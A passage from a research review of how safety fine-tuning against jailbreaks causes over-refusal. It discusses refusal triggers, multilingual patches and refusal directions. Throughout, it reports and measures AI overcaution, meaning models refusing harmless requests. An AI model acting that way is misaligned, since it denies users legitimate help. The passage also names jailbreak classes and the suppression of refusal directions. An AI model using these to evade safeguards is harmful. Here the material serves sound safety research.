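Differences between the models can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 3% of the harmless prompts before its patch, so its rate had little room to fall, while Llama-3.1-8B refused far more of OR-Bench's hard subset. But the same Llama model's refusals on that subset fell after a many-shot patch and rose from 28.9% to 50.8% or 80.3% when Park and colleagues gave it a past-tense patch.

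The training answers are a more promising explanation. The past-tense patch paired all 394 past-tense prompts with the same fixed sentence, whereas the many-shot patch used refusals written for each request and paired many of its attack prompts with helpful answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how much the wording of refusals matters. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the answers to the harmful ones. The table shows how many of XSTest's harmless questions Llama-3.1-8B then answered, as judged by Llama-3.3-70B.

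| Training answer to a harmful request | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal phrase and a reason | 39% |
| Stock refusal phrase alone | 48% |
| One of 15 varied refusal phrases and a reason | 55% |
| Reason alone | 71% |

Varied wording helped, which fits the difference between the two patches. But adding a reason to a stock phrase did not help, and the answers in the many-shot patch usually contained both a refusal and a reason. Kim and Kim's results therefore support only part of this explanation. They also come from a base model's first safety training, and a chat model that has already learned when to refuse may react less strongly.

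The harmless training data probably mattered too. In the many-shot patch, some long prompts full of examples led to refusals and others to normal answers, so the model had to base its responses on the request, not just the prompt's form. The past-tense patch paired its refusals with general conversations, which did not deliberately include harmless questions in the past tense or on alarming topics. A model could fit those data by treating either feature as a reason to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such harmless cues refusal triggers.

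The jailbreak class may also matter. Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two further patches, each with a 30% share of refusals, one against strings of characters optimised to defeat refusals and the other against requests rewritten in formal logic. Over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 28.9% to 2.3% and 1.6%, but refusals of toxic requests also fell, from 88.5% to 66.1% and 59.3%. The models had therefore become less cautious about plain requests in general, rather than better at judging which ones were harmful. Unlike ordinary past-tense questions, these attacks look very different from normal requests, so the models may have learned to refuse only the strange ones.

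Finally, the many-shot patch used a tenth of the learning rate that Park and colleagues used for their past-tense patches. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and smaller changes might do less damage to behaviour that the patch doesn't target.

Neither research team varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Most plausibly, the past-tense patch gave the model too little reason to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resembled them. Researchers could test this by repeating the patch with the same refusals and adding harmless past-tense questions with normal answers. If over-refusal then stayed low, the lack of such harmless examples probably caused it in the original patch.

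### How many users would notice?

Even a moderate rise in over-refusal can affect many more people than the number of attackers the patch stops, because attackers are usually a small minority. In an example with invented numbers, a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 try a past-tense jailbreak and 10,000 send one borderline benign prompt each. The example assumes that the rates measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo apply, with 20 attempts per attacker and GPT-4 as the judge, and that the patch doesn't affect the other users.

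Without a patch, 74 attacks succeed and the model wrongly refuses 300 people. With the 5% patch, no attacks succeed, but the model wrongly refuses 2,200 people, an increase of 1,900, or about 26 for each attack stopped.

The 2% patch stops 50 attacks and causes 300 more wrong refusals, or six per attack stopped. The 5% patch stops another 24 attacks but adds 1,600 wrong refusals, a much higher ratio of about 67 per additional attack stopped.

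For any patch that increases over-refusal, the general calculation is

extra refusals per attack stopped = (borderline users / attackers) × (rise in over-refusal / fall in ASR)

The ratio of users varies by service and can easily matter more than the differences between patches. If only 1,000 people sent borderline prompts, the 5% patch would cause 2.6 extra refusals per attack stopped. Real users' prompts may also be easier to recognise as harmless than those in JailbreakBench, which would lower the figure further.

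Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacks could do. A developer might accept 26 needless refusals to prevent one person from getting serious help with a weapon, but not to prevent one offensive poem. The benefit is also smaller if some of the 74 attackers switch to another jailbreak class.

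## Why does refusal training spread to harmless requests?

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, asking for help and wanting to make a video are both ordinary. Fine-tuning pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, without showing which part was the problem. Xue and colleagues argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model therefore learns to associate the harmless parts with refusal too. These parts are the refusal triggers, and the model may refuse a harmless request that contains them.

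### The training loss

Xue and colleagues describe safety fine-tuning as minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

L(θ) = α Σ ℓ(x_h, y_r; θ) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(x_b, y_a; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The first sum runs over the harmful examples, each a harmful prompt x_h with a refusal y_r. The second runs over the benign examples, each a harmless prompt x_b with a helpful answer y_a. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the training answer, so it is large when that probability is low. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums, and at α = 1 the second sum has zero weight.

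The setup follows *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which set α, the weight on refusals, to 0.2. It used 256 harmful examples and took its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. It averaged each loss over its dataset, whereas Xue and colleagues write the losses as sums. With averages, the refusals carry 20% of the weight however many ordinary conversations there are. If there are 22,000 conversations, each refusal counts about 21 times as much as each conversation. If the losses were summed instead, all the refusals together would carry only about 0.3% of the weight. The share of refusals in a dataset therefore doesn't show how strongly they affect training unless one also knows how the developer weighted them.

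A simplified model shows how harmless words can become triggers. Suppose each cue in a prompt has a weight, the weights add up to a score s, and the model refuses with probability σ(s), where σ is the same function as in the DPO formula. Training on a harmful prompt with a refusal raises the weight of every cue in the prompt by η(1 − σ(s)) per step, where η is the learning rate, so "break into" and "filing cabinet" gain equally. Training on a harmless prompt with an answer lowers the weight of each cue in it by ησ(s) per step. General conversations often contain "explain the steps", which brings that weight back down, but few contain "filing cabinet", so its weight stays high. A real language model is far more complicated, but it too can only learn that a cue is harmless from examples that contain the cue or something like it.

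### What remains without the harmful words

To find the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training prompt. One prompt was a request for a way to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The resulting trigger was a request for a way to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". If GPT-4o did not give a helpful answer to a trigger, the researchers repeated the extraction.

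They then had GPT-4o paraphrase each trigger at three levels of closeness. The closest paraphrase kept every element and changed only the wording. The next could drop one element, in this example the word "legally". The loosest could drop any element, and in this example it became a question about safely obtaining documents in an office.

The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 8B refused these prompts before and after SFT. An outside developer had already trained this version to stop refusing, so it refused almost none of them before SFT.

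| Test prompts | Before | After, α = 0.2 | After, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted triggers | 3.63% | 71.37% | 100.00% |
| Same elements, new wording | 3.23% | 70.56% | 100.00% |
| One element dropped | 3.21% | 64.26% | 99.60% |
| Loosest paraphrases | 2.01% | 45.38% | 96.39% |

At α = 0.2, refusals rose from nine to 177 of the 248 triggers, far more than chance could produce. Refusals also became less common as the paraphrases became less similar to the training prompts, which fits the account. But the model still refused almost half of the loosest paraphrases, so much of what it learned was broader than the details of each prompt. The results for α = 1 provide little evidence either way, because a model trained only on refusals will refuse almost anything.

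Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, whose original safety training was intact. They trained it to refuse even after a few words of a compliant answer. With α at 0.2, its refusal rate rose from 22.18% to 66.94% on the triggers and from 3.21% to 31.73% on the loosest paraphrases. The effect doesn't depend on using a model that has lost its refusals.

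### Can a single word be a trigger?

The filing-cabinet prompts resemble the training data in many ways at once, whereas *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a single word. In VLGuard, a safety dataset for models that read both images and text, queries opening with "Share" occurred only among the unsafe examples. After fine-tuning on a mix that included VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 4.48% of safe queries, but 91.76% of the same queries when they were rewritten to begin with "Share". The original model refused 0.36% in both cases. The word has nothing to do with harm, so its link with refusals in the training data is the most plausible cause.

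Kim and Kim deliberately created a link between single words and refusal in text-only models. They trained five versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful requests, with answers that explained what was wrong but contained no stock refusal. They then chose a different word for each version ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot") and added a refusal phrase only to the answers to requests containing that word, about 51 per version. They tested every version on 50 harmless questions per word, and Llama-3.3-70B judged the responses. On average, a version answered 61% of the questions containing its own word, while the other four versions answered 72% of the same questions.

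This evidence is good causal evidence because only the placement of the refusal phrase varied, and it doesn't rely on keyword scoring. But the effect is much smaller than in *Safety Mirage*. For "kill" and "money", the gap was about three questions out of 50, which could be chance. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that the explanations taught every version to avoid giving harmful help even without the phrase, so the phrase made less difference.

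Kim and Kim also showed that the repeated opening itself makes the model answer fewer harmless questions. They put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation in the safety data, with no refusal phrase. The model then answered 44% of XSTest's harmless questions, only slightly more than with a stock refusal phrase and far fewer than with the explanation alone. A model trained to give the same opening to many different prompts apparently learns to produce it easily, even when the words are friendly.

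### Similarity inside the model

Xue and colleagues tested whether refusals spread to harmless requests that resemble the triggers by comparing the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They took the states at the last token of each prompt, from the 15th layer onward, and measured how closely they pointed in the same direction. For each query in Koala, a collection of ordinary user questions, they found the five to 20 nearest triggers. The queries that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the queries it answered.

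The result is weaker than it seems, since two prompts could look alike simply because the model is about to refuse both. The later layers may already encode the decision to refuse by the last token, and this model, Llama 2 trained with α = 1, refused about 95% of the triggers. A better test would measure the similarity before the safety training and check whether it predicts which requests the model later refuses.

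Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used a measure that doesn't have this problem. They started from a standard result about gradient training. When a model trains on prompt x with a refusal, the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly the model's outputs on two prompts depend on its weights. It is large when weight changes that alter one answer would also alter the other. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful, 25 borderline benign and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful and borderline prompts was high from the start and hardly changed during safety training.

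They conclude that the similarity comes from pretraining. Xue and colleagues place the origin of the problem later, but the two explanations are compatible. Pretraining may determine which prompts the model treats alike, and the safety data may then determine which of these groups it learns to refuse.

To test their explanation, Lu and colleagues trained models to represent harmful and borderline prompts differently before giving them the usual safety training. With this extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 34% without it. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts was almost the same, at 94% and 95%. The OR-Bench rates come from a filter for refusal phrases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

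Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why a few refusals can outweigh many helpful answers. They define a margin for each borderline prompt x:

m(x) = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x)

A small training step on harmful examples changes this margin by approximately

η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients of the loss on the borderline prompt when the training answer is a refusal or a helpful answer, and g_harm is the average gradient from the harmful examples. If g_harm aligns more closely with g_refuse, the step makes the model more likely to refuse the borderline prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this was the case. The gradients from harmful examples also resembled each other and so added up, whereas those from harmless examples pointed in many different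 directions. Ordinary requests were much less exposed than borderline ones, because their gradients had little in common with those from harmful examples.

### Training on the triggers

If the model refuses harmless requests because it has only seen their features paired with refusals, training it to answer the triggers should help. Xue and colleagues replaced Alpaca's roughly 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless examples made from the triggers. The table gives the results for the Llama 3 model without refusals. They identified refusals by keyword matching, and an answer to a harmful request counted towards the attack success rate (ASR) if it contained no refusal phrase. They apparently made one attempt per request.

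| Test | Before SFT | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusals of harmless prompts* | | | |
| Koala (general questions) | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| GSM-8k (school mathematics) | 0.00% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1k (database queries) | 0.80% | 99.10% | 5.40% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.00% | 96.00% | 56.00% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| *ASR on harmful prompts* | | | |
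| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.00% | 0.00% | 3.00% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0.00% | 2.12% |

With about a hundredth as many harmless examples, the model refused far fewer harmless prompts on every test. The attack success rate was a few points higher, but still far below its starting level. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that also lacked refusals showed the same pattern.

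The best evidence that resemblance matters comes from a smaller comparison, in which Xue and colleagues made the harmless training examples from the looser paraphrases. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% with the original triggers to 54.56% with one element dropped and 60.34% with the loosest paraphrases, both close to the result with Alpaca. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 7.95% to about 4%, so part of the lower over-refusal with the original triggers came with a loss of safety.

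The mathematics result is harder to explain. School word problems have almost nothing in common with a request about a filing cabinet, yet the model trained with Alpaca refused 95.75% of them. In the earlier test with α at 0.2, a model from the same starting point refused only 71.37% of the triggers. If refusals spread only through resemblance to the triggers, the triggers should have the higher refusal rate. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to answer prompts that looked like Alpaca and to refuse most others. Training with the triggers would prevent this too, because they look so much like the harmful prompts that the model could only tell the two sets apart by whether a prompt was harmful.

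The training method also seems to matter. When Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama model using reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, the model refused none of the mathematics problems, even with Alpaca. It still refused 98.48% of OR-Bench's hard subset with Alpaca, compared with 57.09% with the triggers. But the triggers weakened safety more here, with an attack success rate on SORRY-Bench of 25.33%, compared with 8.22% with Alpaca.

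There are three reasons for caution about the size of the benefit:

- **Keyword scoring.** Xue and colleagues report that the Llama 2 chat model refused 4.93% of OR-Bench's hard subset before their training. Chen and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, found that the same model failed to comply with about 74% of the prompts they held out from this subset. Different prompts or instructions may explain some of the gap, but keyword matching probably missed many refusals, so part of the measured rise may only reflect a change in wording.
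- **The starting models.** The two models in the main SFT comparison had to learn refusing again from a small dataset, so a patch on a model that already refuses may cause less over-refusal.
- **The refusals that remain.** Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting level. Their figures for SFT don't support this. The Llama model still refused more than half of the prompts on the two tests closest to harmful requests, compared with 10% and 17% at the start.

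Chen and colleagues provide some support that doesn't rely on keyword scoring. They fine-tuned ordinary chat models on 200 harmful, 200 harmless and 100 borderline prompts, training them to refuse only the harmful ones. On OKTest, a set of borderline prompts that they didn't use in training, compliance rose from 76% to 92% for Llama 2 7B and from 64% to 75% for Gemma 7B. On OR-Bench's hard subset, compliance rose from 26% to 66% for Llama but fell from 62% to 58% for Gemma. They didn't train comparison models without the borderline prompts, so the gains could have other causes.

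A few matched examples may also have little effect in a large dataset. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 harmless questions to a mix of about 21,000 examples. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 53% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset instead of 34%, but Llama-3-8B stayed at 59%. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, the triggers were the only harmless examples, so no other harmless examples diluted their effect.

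### How the weights change

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana et al., 2024) examines how safety fine-tuning produces refusals inside a model. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every request combined a task with an object, like "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb". Most tasks were safe with some objects and unsafe with others, so the task alone usually didn't determine whether a request was safe. They then applied SFT, DPO or unlearning, which here means training the model away from harmful answers.

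They compared a layer's weight matrix before and after this training. If W is the matrix before training and ΔW is the change, an input a now produces

(W + ΔW) a = W a + ΔW a

The second term, ΔW a, was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. It also pointed in directions that W hardly used, so later layers could easily distinguish it from the layer's normal output. Safety training had in effect added a detector for unsafe requests and left the processing of safe requests almost unchanged.

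Successful jailbreaks produced internal signals close to those of safe requests, so ΔW hardly responded to them. One type of jailbreak used synonyms for task words in the safety data that did not themselves appear there. Jain and colleagues used these synonyms to represent languages that safety training leaves out. The model could still carry out the task, but the detector didn't flag the request as unsafe.

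Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but there they compared base models with chat models, which differ in instruction tuning as well as safety training. The artificial language therefore better isolates the effect of safety training.

Differences in training data can explain why the change barely affected safe inputs in the artificial language, while Xue and colleagues found heavy over-refusal. In the artificial language, the same task words appeared in safe and unsafe examples, much as they do when the triggers serve as harmless examples. Alpaca provides few safe examples that share words with the unsafe ones, so a detector trained with it can respond to harmless features and still fit the data.

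Real over-refusals may also be more varied than a single detector would produce. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless tasks on alarming text, such as translating a violent sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction in the hidden states captured much of the difference between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The direction for over-refusal overlapped only partly with the first (a cosine similarity of 0.41, where 1 means identical) and varied from task to task. Training on harmless examples of one task may therefore do little to prevent over-refusal in another.

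### What this means for a narrow patch

A patch is especially likely to create triggers because all its harmful examples share one form. Suppose that a feature appears in n_r training prompts with refusals and n_a with helpful answers. A model that looked only at this feature would find a refusal in a share

n_r / (n_r + n_a)

of the cases. If a translation patch contains Swahili only in harmful prompts, the share is 100%, and the language predicts refusals as well as the harm does. The past-tense patch may have had the same problem.

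Adding ordinary Swahili conversations would lower the share of harmful prompts among those in Swahili, but not among Swahili prompts on alarming topics. If all the harmless Swahili prompts are about recipes and travel, the model may still learn to refuse Swahili questions about poisons, including one from a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. On the trigger account, the patch therefore needs harmless prompts that share both the language and the topics of the harmful ones. Without them, over-refusal should rise most on prompts with both features and less on prompts with only one.

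In the mechanism that Jain and colleagues describe, the new wording doesn't activate the model's detector before the patch, so the patch has to make it do so. If the model already represents a harmful request in Swahili much like its English version, a small change may connect it to the existing detector and leave harmless Swahili requests alone. If the model understands Swahili poorly, the patch has less to connect to the detector, and the language itself may be the easiest feature to learn. Over-refusal should then be worst in the languages the model knows least well, unless the harmless examples in those languages prevent it.

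## Do patched languages refuse more harmless requests?

Patching a language can make a model refuse more harmless requests in it, but the effect depends heavily on the model. In the largest experiment so far, safety training in 44 languages raised Olmo-3-7B's over-refusal rate outside English about eightfold, while Apertus-8B refused fewer harmless prompts than before. The training also changed how often the models refused in languages that weren't in the training data.

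### An early patch in ten languages

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made one of the first patches against translated requests, using a method they call Self-Defence. They gave ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) a few examples and had it write 50 English training pairs. Of these, 30% were harmful requests with refusals and 70% were ordinary requests with helpful answers. ChatGPT then translated the pairs into nine other languages, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all 500 pairs.

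For the test, native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into the same nine languages. GPT-4 judged an English translation of one answer per request. The patch cut the share of unsafe answers from 10.19% to 3.95%. When a role-play jailbreak came before each request, the share fell from 80.92% to 60.00%, a much smaller relative drop. That would make sense if competing objectives are harder to patch than mismatched generalization.

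The training data had 15 refusals and 35 helpful answers in each language, so the language alone didn't signal a harmful request. But Deng and colleagues didn't test whether patching made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

The closest evidence comes from further runs that varied the share of harmful pairs in the data. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 40% both with no harmful pairs and with 30%. It fell to 32% when 70% of the pairs were harmful, and to 23% when all of them were. On X-CSQA, a test of common sense, accuracy went from 53% to 47% without a steady trend. Each score rests on only 180 questions. XNLI offers three answers, so guessing would give about 33%. A score of 23% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, and some of those failures may have been refusals.

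### Forty-four languages at once

Neuwinger and colleagues provide much more detailed evidence, because they both trained and tested models on MSafeTemp, their dataset of matched harmful and harmless prompts. Their training data contained about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 201,000 harmless ones with helpful answers, in 44 languages. About 25,000 of the harmless prompts were short requests, included because almost all the short requests in the safety data would otherwise have been paired with refusals. If refusal triggers cause over-refusal, such data should keep it low, because the harmless prompts share the language and form of the harmful ones.

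Refusals made up 10.5% of the weight in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), their harmless counterparts 16%, and general instructions the remaining 73.5%. Apertus trained on the full mix, while Llama and Olmo trained on a 400,000-example sample with the same proportions. Each model then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) on its own answers.

The test used 200 other requests in 60 languages, including 16 languages that did not appear in the training data. The models gave one answer per prompt, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B judged it. The table shows rates before SFT and after DPO. The over-refusal rate for each group of languages is the simple average of the published rates for the languages in that group.

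| Model | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, 43 other patched languages | Over-refusal, 16 held-out languages | ASR, 43 patched languages | ASR, 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 20.8% → 6.2% | 11.4% → 6.5% | 6.9% → 5.7% | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.8% | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.6% → 22.1% | 2.3% → 14.1% | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

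The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply in all three models, but the side effects differed widely. Apertus refused fewer harmless prompts in 50 of the 59 languages other than English. Its successor, Apertus-v1.5-8B, improved even more, with its refusal rate on harmless prompts falling from 33.0% to 7.7% in English and from 23.2% to 6.0% on average in the other languages. Both models had refused many harmless prompts before the training, which corrected much of this.

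In Olmo, over-refusal rose in 56 of the 59 languages. It went from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian. A developer who tested only in English would have seen no change. Chance can't explain the rise in the average over all 60 languages, which had a 95% interval of 2.1%–3.3% before training and 17.9%–21.8% after.

Llama's average rate of refusing harmless requests changed little, but the rate in some languages changed a lot. It rose in 31 languages and fell in 25. In Vietnamese it dropped from 14.5% to 1.9%, while in Bengali it rose from 0.3% to 10.6%.

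A second test used the 500 requests that Neuwinger and colleagues had held back from the training source, in the 44 patched languages. Average over-refusal again rose in Olmo (from 3.1% to 13.7%) and fell in Apertus (from 12.5% to 8.0%). In Llama it fell from 7.4% to 2.6%, so its small rise on the main test may depend on the prompts.

### How reliable are these rates?

Labelling errors may have added to Olmo's over-refusal rate, which averaged 19.8% after training, but they can't be the main reason it ended so much higher than the rates for Apertus and Llama. Safety professionals endorsed only about 65% of the harmless labels they checked. If the other 35% were all wrong, a model that refused only those prompts would have a higher measured over-refusal rate than Olmo. But Apertus and Llama were tested on the same prompts as Olmo and refused only about 5% to 7% of them after training, with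 ASRs at least as low as Olmo's.

The severity of Olmo's refusals is less clear because the recheck that found mostly hedged or partial refusals after SFT covered only Apertus and Llama. If Olmo's refusals were similar, many Swahili speakers would have received a cautious answer instead of a flat refusal.

Rates for single languages can also be based on very few answers. Neuwinger and colleagues counted only answers that the judge could score, and each of the three trained models had fewer than 30 of these in at least one language. For example, over-refusal in Apertus rose from 0% to 27.3% in Yoruba, but six refusals in 22 answers would produce that figure. The rise could be real, but it needs to be confirmed on a larger sample.

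The cause of the changes in over-refusal is uncertain too. General instructions made up most of the training, and the experiment has no control copy trained on them alone, so they may have caused some of the change.

### Does leaving a language out protect it?

If a model learned to treat the patched languages as signs of harm, over-refusal should rise more in those languages than in held-out ones. This happened only in Olmo, where over-refusal rose by an average of 19.5 points in patched languages and 11.8 in held-out ones. In Llama, over-refusal rose more in the held-out languages, and in Apertus it fell more in the patched ones.

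Even Olmo's gap is hard to attribute to the patch, because the held-out group includes several languages Olmo probably handles very poorly, such as Georgian, Maltese and Basque. A fairer comparison pairs each held-out language with closely related patched languages.

| Held-out language | Olmo's over-refusal | Related patched languages |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 0.8% → 28.3% | Croatian 0.4% → 23.2%, Serbian 0.4% → 23.8% |
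| Belarusian | 8.8% → 36.1% | Ukrainian 2.7% → 23.4%, Russian 11.0% → 16.8% |
| Icelandic | 0.8% → 28.7% | Norwegian 1.8% → 28.5%, Danish 1.7% → 26.6% |
| Urdu | 1.2% → 17.4% | Hindi 2.6% → 12.2% |
| Galician | 6.0% → 11.1% | Portuguese 1.4% → 17.6%, Spanish 6.5% → 12.3% |

In four of the five rows, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose at least as much in the held-out language as in its patched relatives. This is unsurprising for the closest pairs, since a model that can process Croatian can also process most Bosnian. A developer therefore can't prevent the side effect in a language just by leaving that language out of the patch.

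Leaving a language out might even increase over-refusal in it. In Llama, over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 16.4% in Icelandic, while it fell in Norwegian, Danish and Swedish. In Basque, Irish and Welsh, all held out, it rose by 7 to 15 points in both Llama and Apertus. One possible explanation is that refusals spread easily to new languages, while the harmless examples mainly help in the languages they are written in. However, these languages were singled out only after the results were known, and poor translations of the test prompts could have affected both models.

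The safety benefit also spread to held-out languages, but less reliably to some of those with the least text. In Apertus, the ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, both held out. In Yoruba and Amharic, which were in the training data, it fell from 26.7% and 31.8% to just over 1%. Developers may need to include training examples in languages like Zulu and Hausa to bring the ASR down as far.

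### Why did Olmo change so much?

A low starting rate leaves more room for a rise, and it may also be misleading. Before training, Olmo refused almost no harmless prompts in Swahili, but it also gave harmful answers to 20.3% of the harmful ones. It may have answered the harmless prompts because it rarely refused anything in Swahili, rather than because it recognized them as harmless. After training taught it to refuse, it refused more prompts of both kinds.

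A low initial refusal rate isn't enough to produce a large increase, however. Before the fine-tuning, Llama refused 4.6% of harmless requests in the patched languages, close to Olmo's 2.6%, and it was trained on the same amount of data in the same proportions. Afterward, Llama refused 4.8% and Olmo refused 22.1%.

A more likely explanation is how well each model understands the languages. Olmo 3's training text was mostly English, whereas Apertus is a Swiss model built for many languages. A model that understands Estonian poorly may recognise the sentence frame and the general topic but miss the words that make the request harmless. After safety fine-tuning, it would refuse both the harmful and harmless versions.

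Olmo's own results fit this idea, though the relationship isn't linear. Over-refusal ended between 12% and 18% in Spanish, German and French, and between 36% and 45% in Korean, Hungarian, Estonian and Swahili. But it was zero in Amharic, Armenian and Georgian, where Olmo may understand too little to recognise even the topic. In Amharic, a patched language, the ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. So the side effect seems to be worst in languages that the model partly understands. Nobody measured comprehension directly in this experiment, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

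### Do languages share one refusal mechanism?

Refusals could spread between languages because the model uses the same internal signal for refusing in all of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this with harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. For each language they computed a refusal direction from the model's hidden states h:

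r = average of h over harmful prompts − average of h over harmless prompts

The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Suppressing the direction from English, German, Chinese or Thai made models answer harmful requests in the other languages too. Adding a direction to the hidden states reduced compliance with harmful requests, in most languages to almost nothing.

Yoruba was an exception. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B still complied with 28% of the harmful Yoruba requests, down from 58%. WildGuard judged the answers after translation into English.

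The models also separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages than in English. This could explain why a patch that works through a shared direction causes more over-refusal in some languages. Suppose each prompt has a harmfulness score, the length of its hidden state along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the score passes a threshold. Let the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. If training places the average harmful prompt z standard deviations above the threshold, the model refuses a share

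Φ(z) of harmful prompts and Φ(z − d) of harmless ones

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With z = 2, the model refuses 97.7% of harmful prompts. In a language with a wide separation of d = 4, it refuses only 2.3% of the harmless ones. At d = 3 it refuses 15.9%, and at d = 2 it refuses half.

Under the same model, a patch could produce a pattern like Olmo's in Swahili. With d = 2 and the average harmful prompt exactly at the threshold, the language model refuses half of the harmful prompts and 2.3% of the harmless ones. If a patch raises all scores by two standard deviations, the language model refuses 97.7% of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. To avoid this, the patch has to increase d by teaching the language model to distinguish the two kinds of prompt in that language. Matched harmless examples should help, provided the language model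 understands the language well enough to learn from them.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) report more hopeful results in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three open models in 23 languages and had GPT-4o-mini judge one answer per prompt. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. However, a direction in the models' representations, computed from high-resource languages, also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than in English, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

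The researchers then built a small classifier from these signals and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. They added the direction when the classifier flagged a prompt as harmful and removed it otherwise. In six low-resource languages, average refusals of harmful prompts rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. With the same examples, AdaSteer, an earlier steering method, made the models refuse about 60% of the harmful prompts and 53% of the harmless ones. Neither method changes the weights, but the contrast suggests that a model can become safer in a low-resource language without refusing many harmless requests if it uses what it already detects.

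An important limit of this result is that the harmless prompts came from Alpaca and mostly had nothing to do with dangerous topics. A signal that separates a request for a bomb from a request for a recipe may not separate the bomb request from a harmless question about explosives. Such borderline prompts would probably lie much closer to the threshold.

Compliance with harmful prompts also varies widely between languages, even with the English refusal direction added. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the earlier analysis on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unmodified model complied with 24.7% of the harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

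Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little reliable effect on refusals in any of the four languages, including their own. In Bashkir, the signal most similar to the English direction appeared in later layers. Ivanova tested only one model, used machine translations and checked them using knowledge of related languages, so the exact figures are uncertain.

These studies suggest that refusal behaviour is widely shared among languages a model handles well and only partly shared with the rest. That fits MSafeTemp's results, in which refusals spread easily from Croatian to Bosnian but the safety gains in Apertus barely reached Zulu. However, Wang et al. and Ivanova used harmful prompts to measure the effect of adding a direction, so we can't tell from their results how many harmless prompts the model would refuse.

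### Other multilingual training runs

Several other studies trained models to refuse in many languages, but they provide little evidence about over-refusal. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, started from the observation that models are safer in languages where they strongly prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. They measure this preference as a gap in average log-probability per token:

G = (1/|y_s|) log π(y_s|x) − (1/|y_u|) log π(y_u|x)

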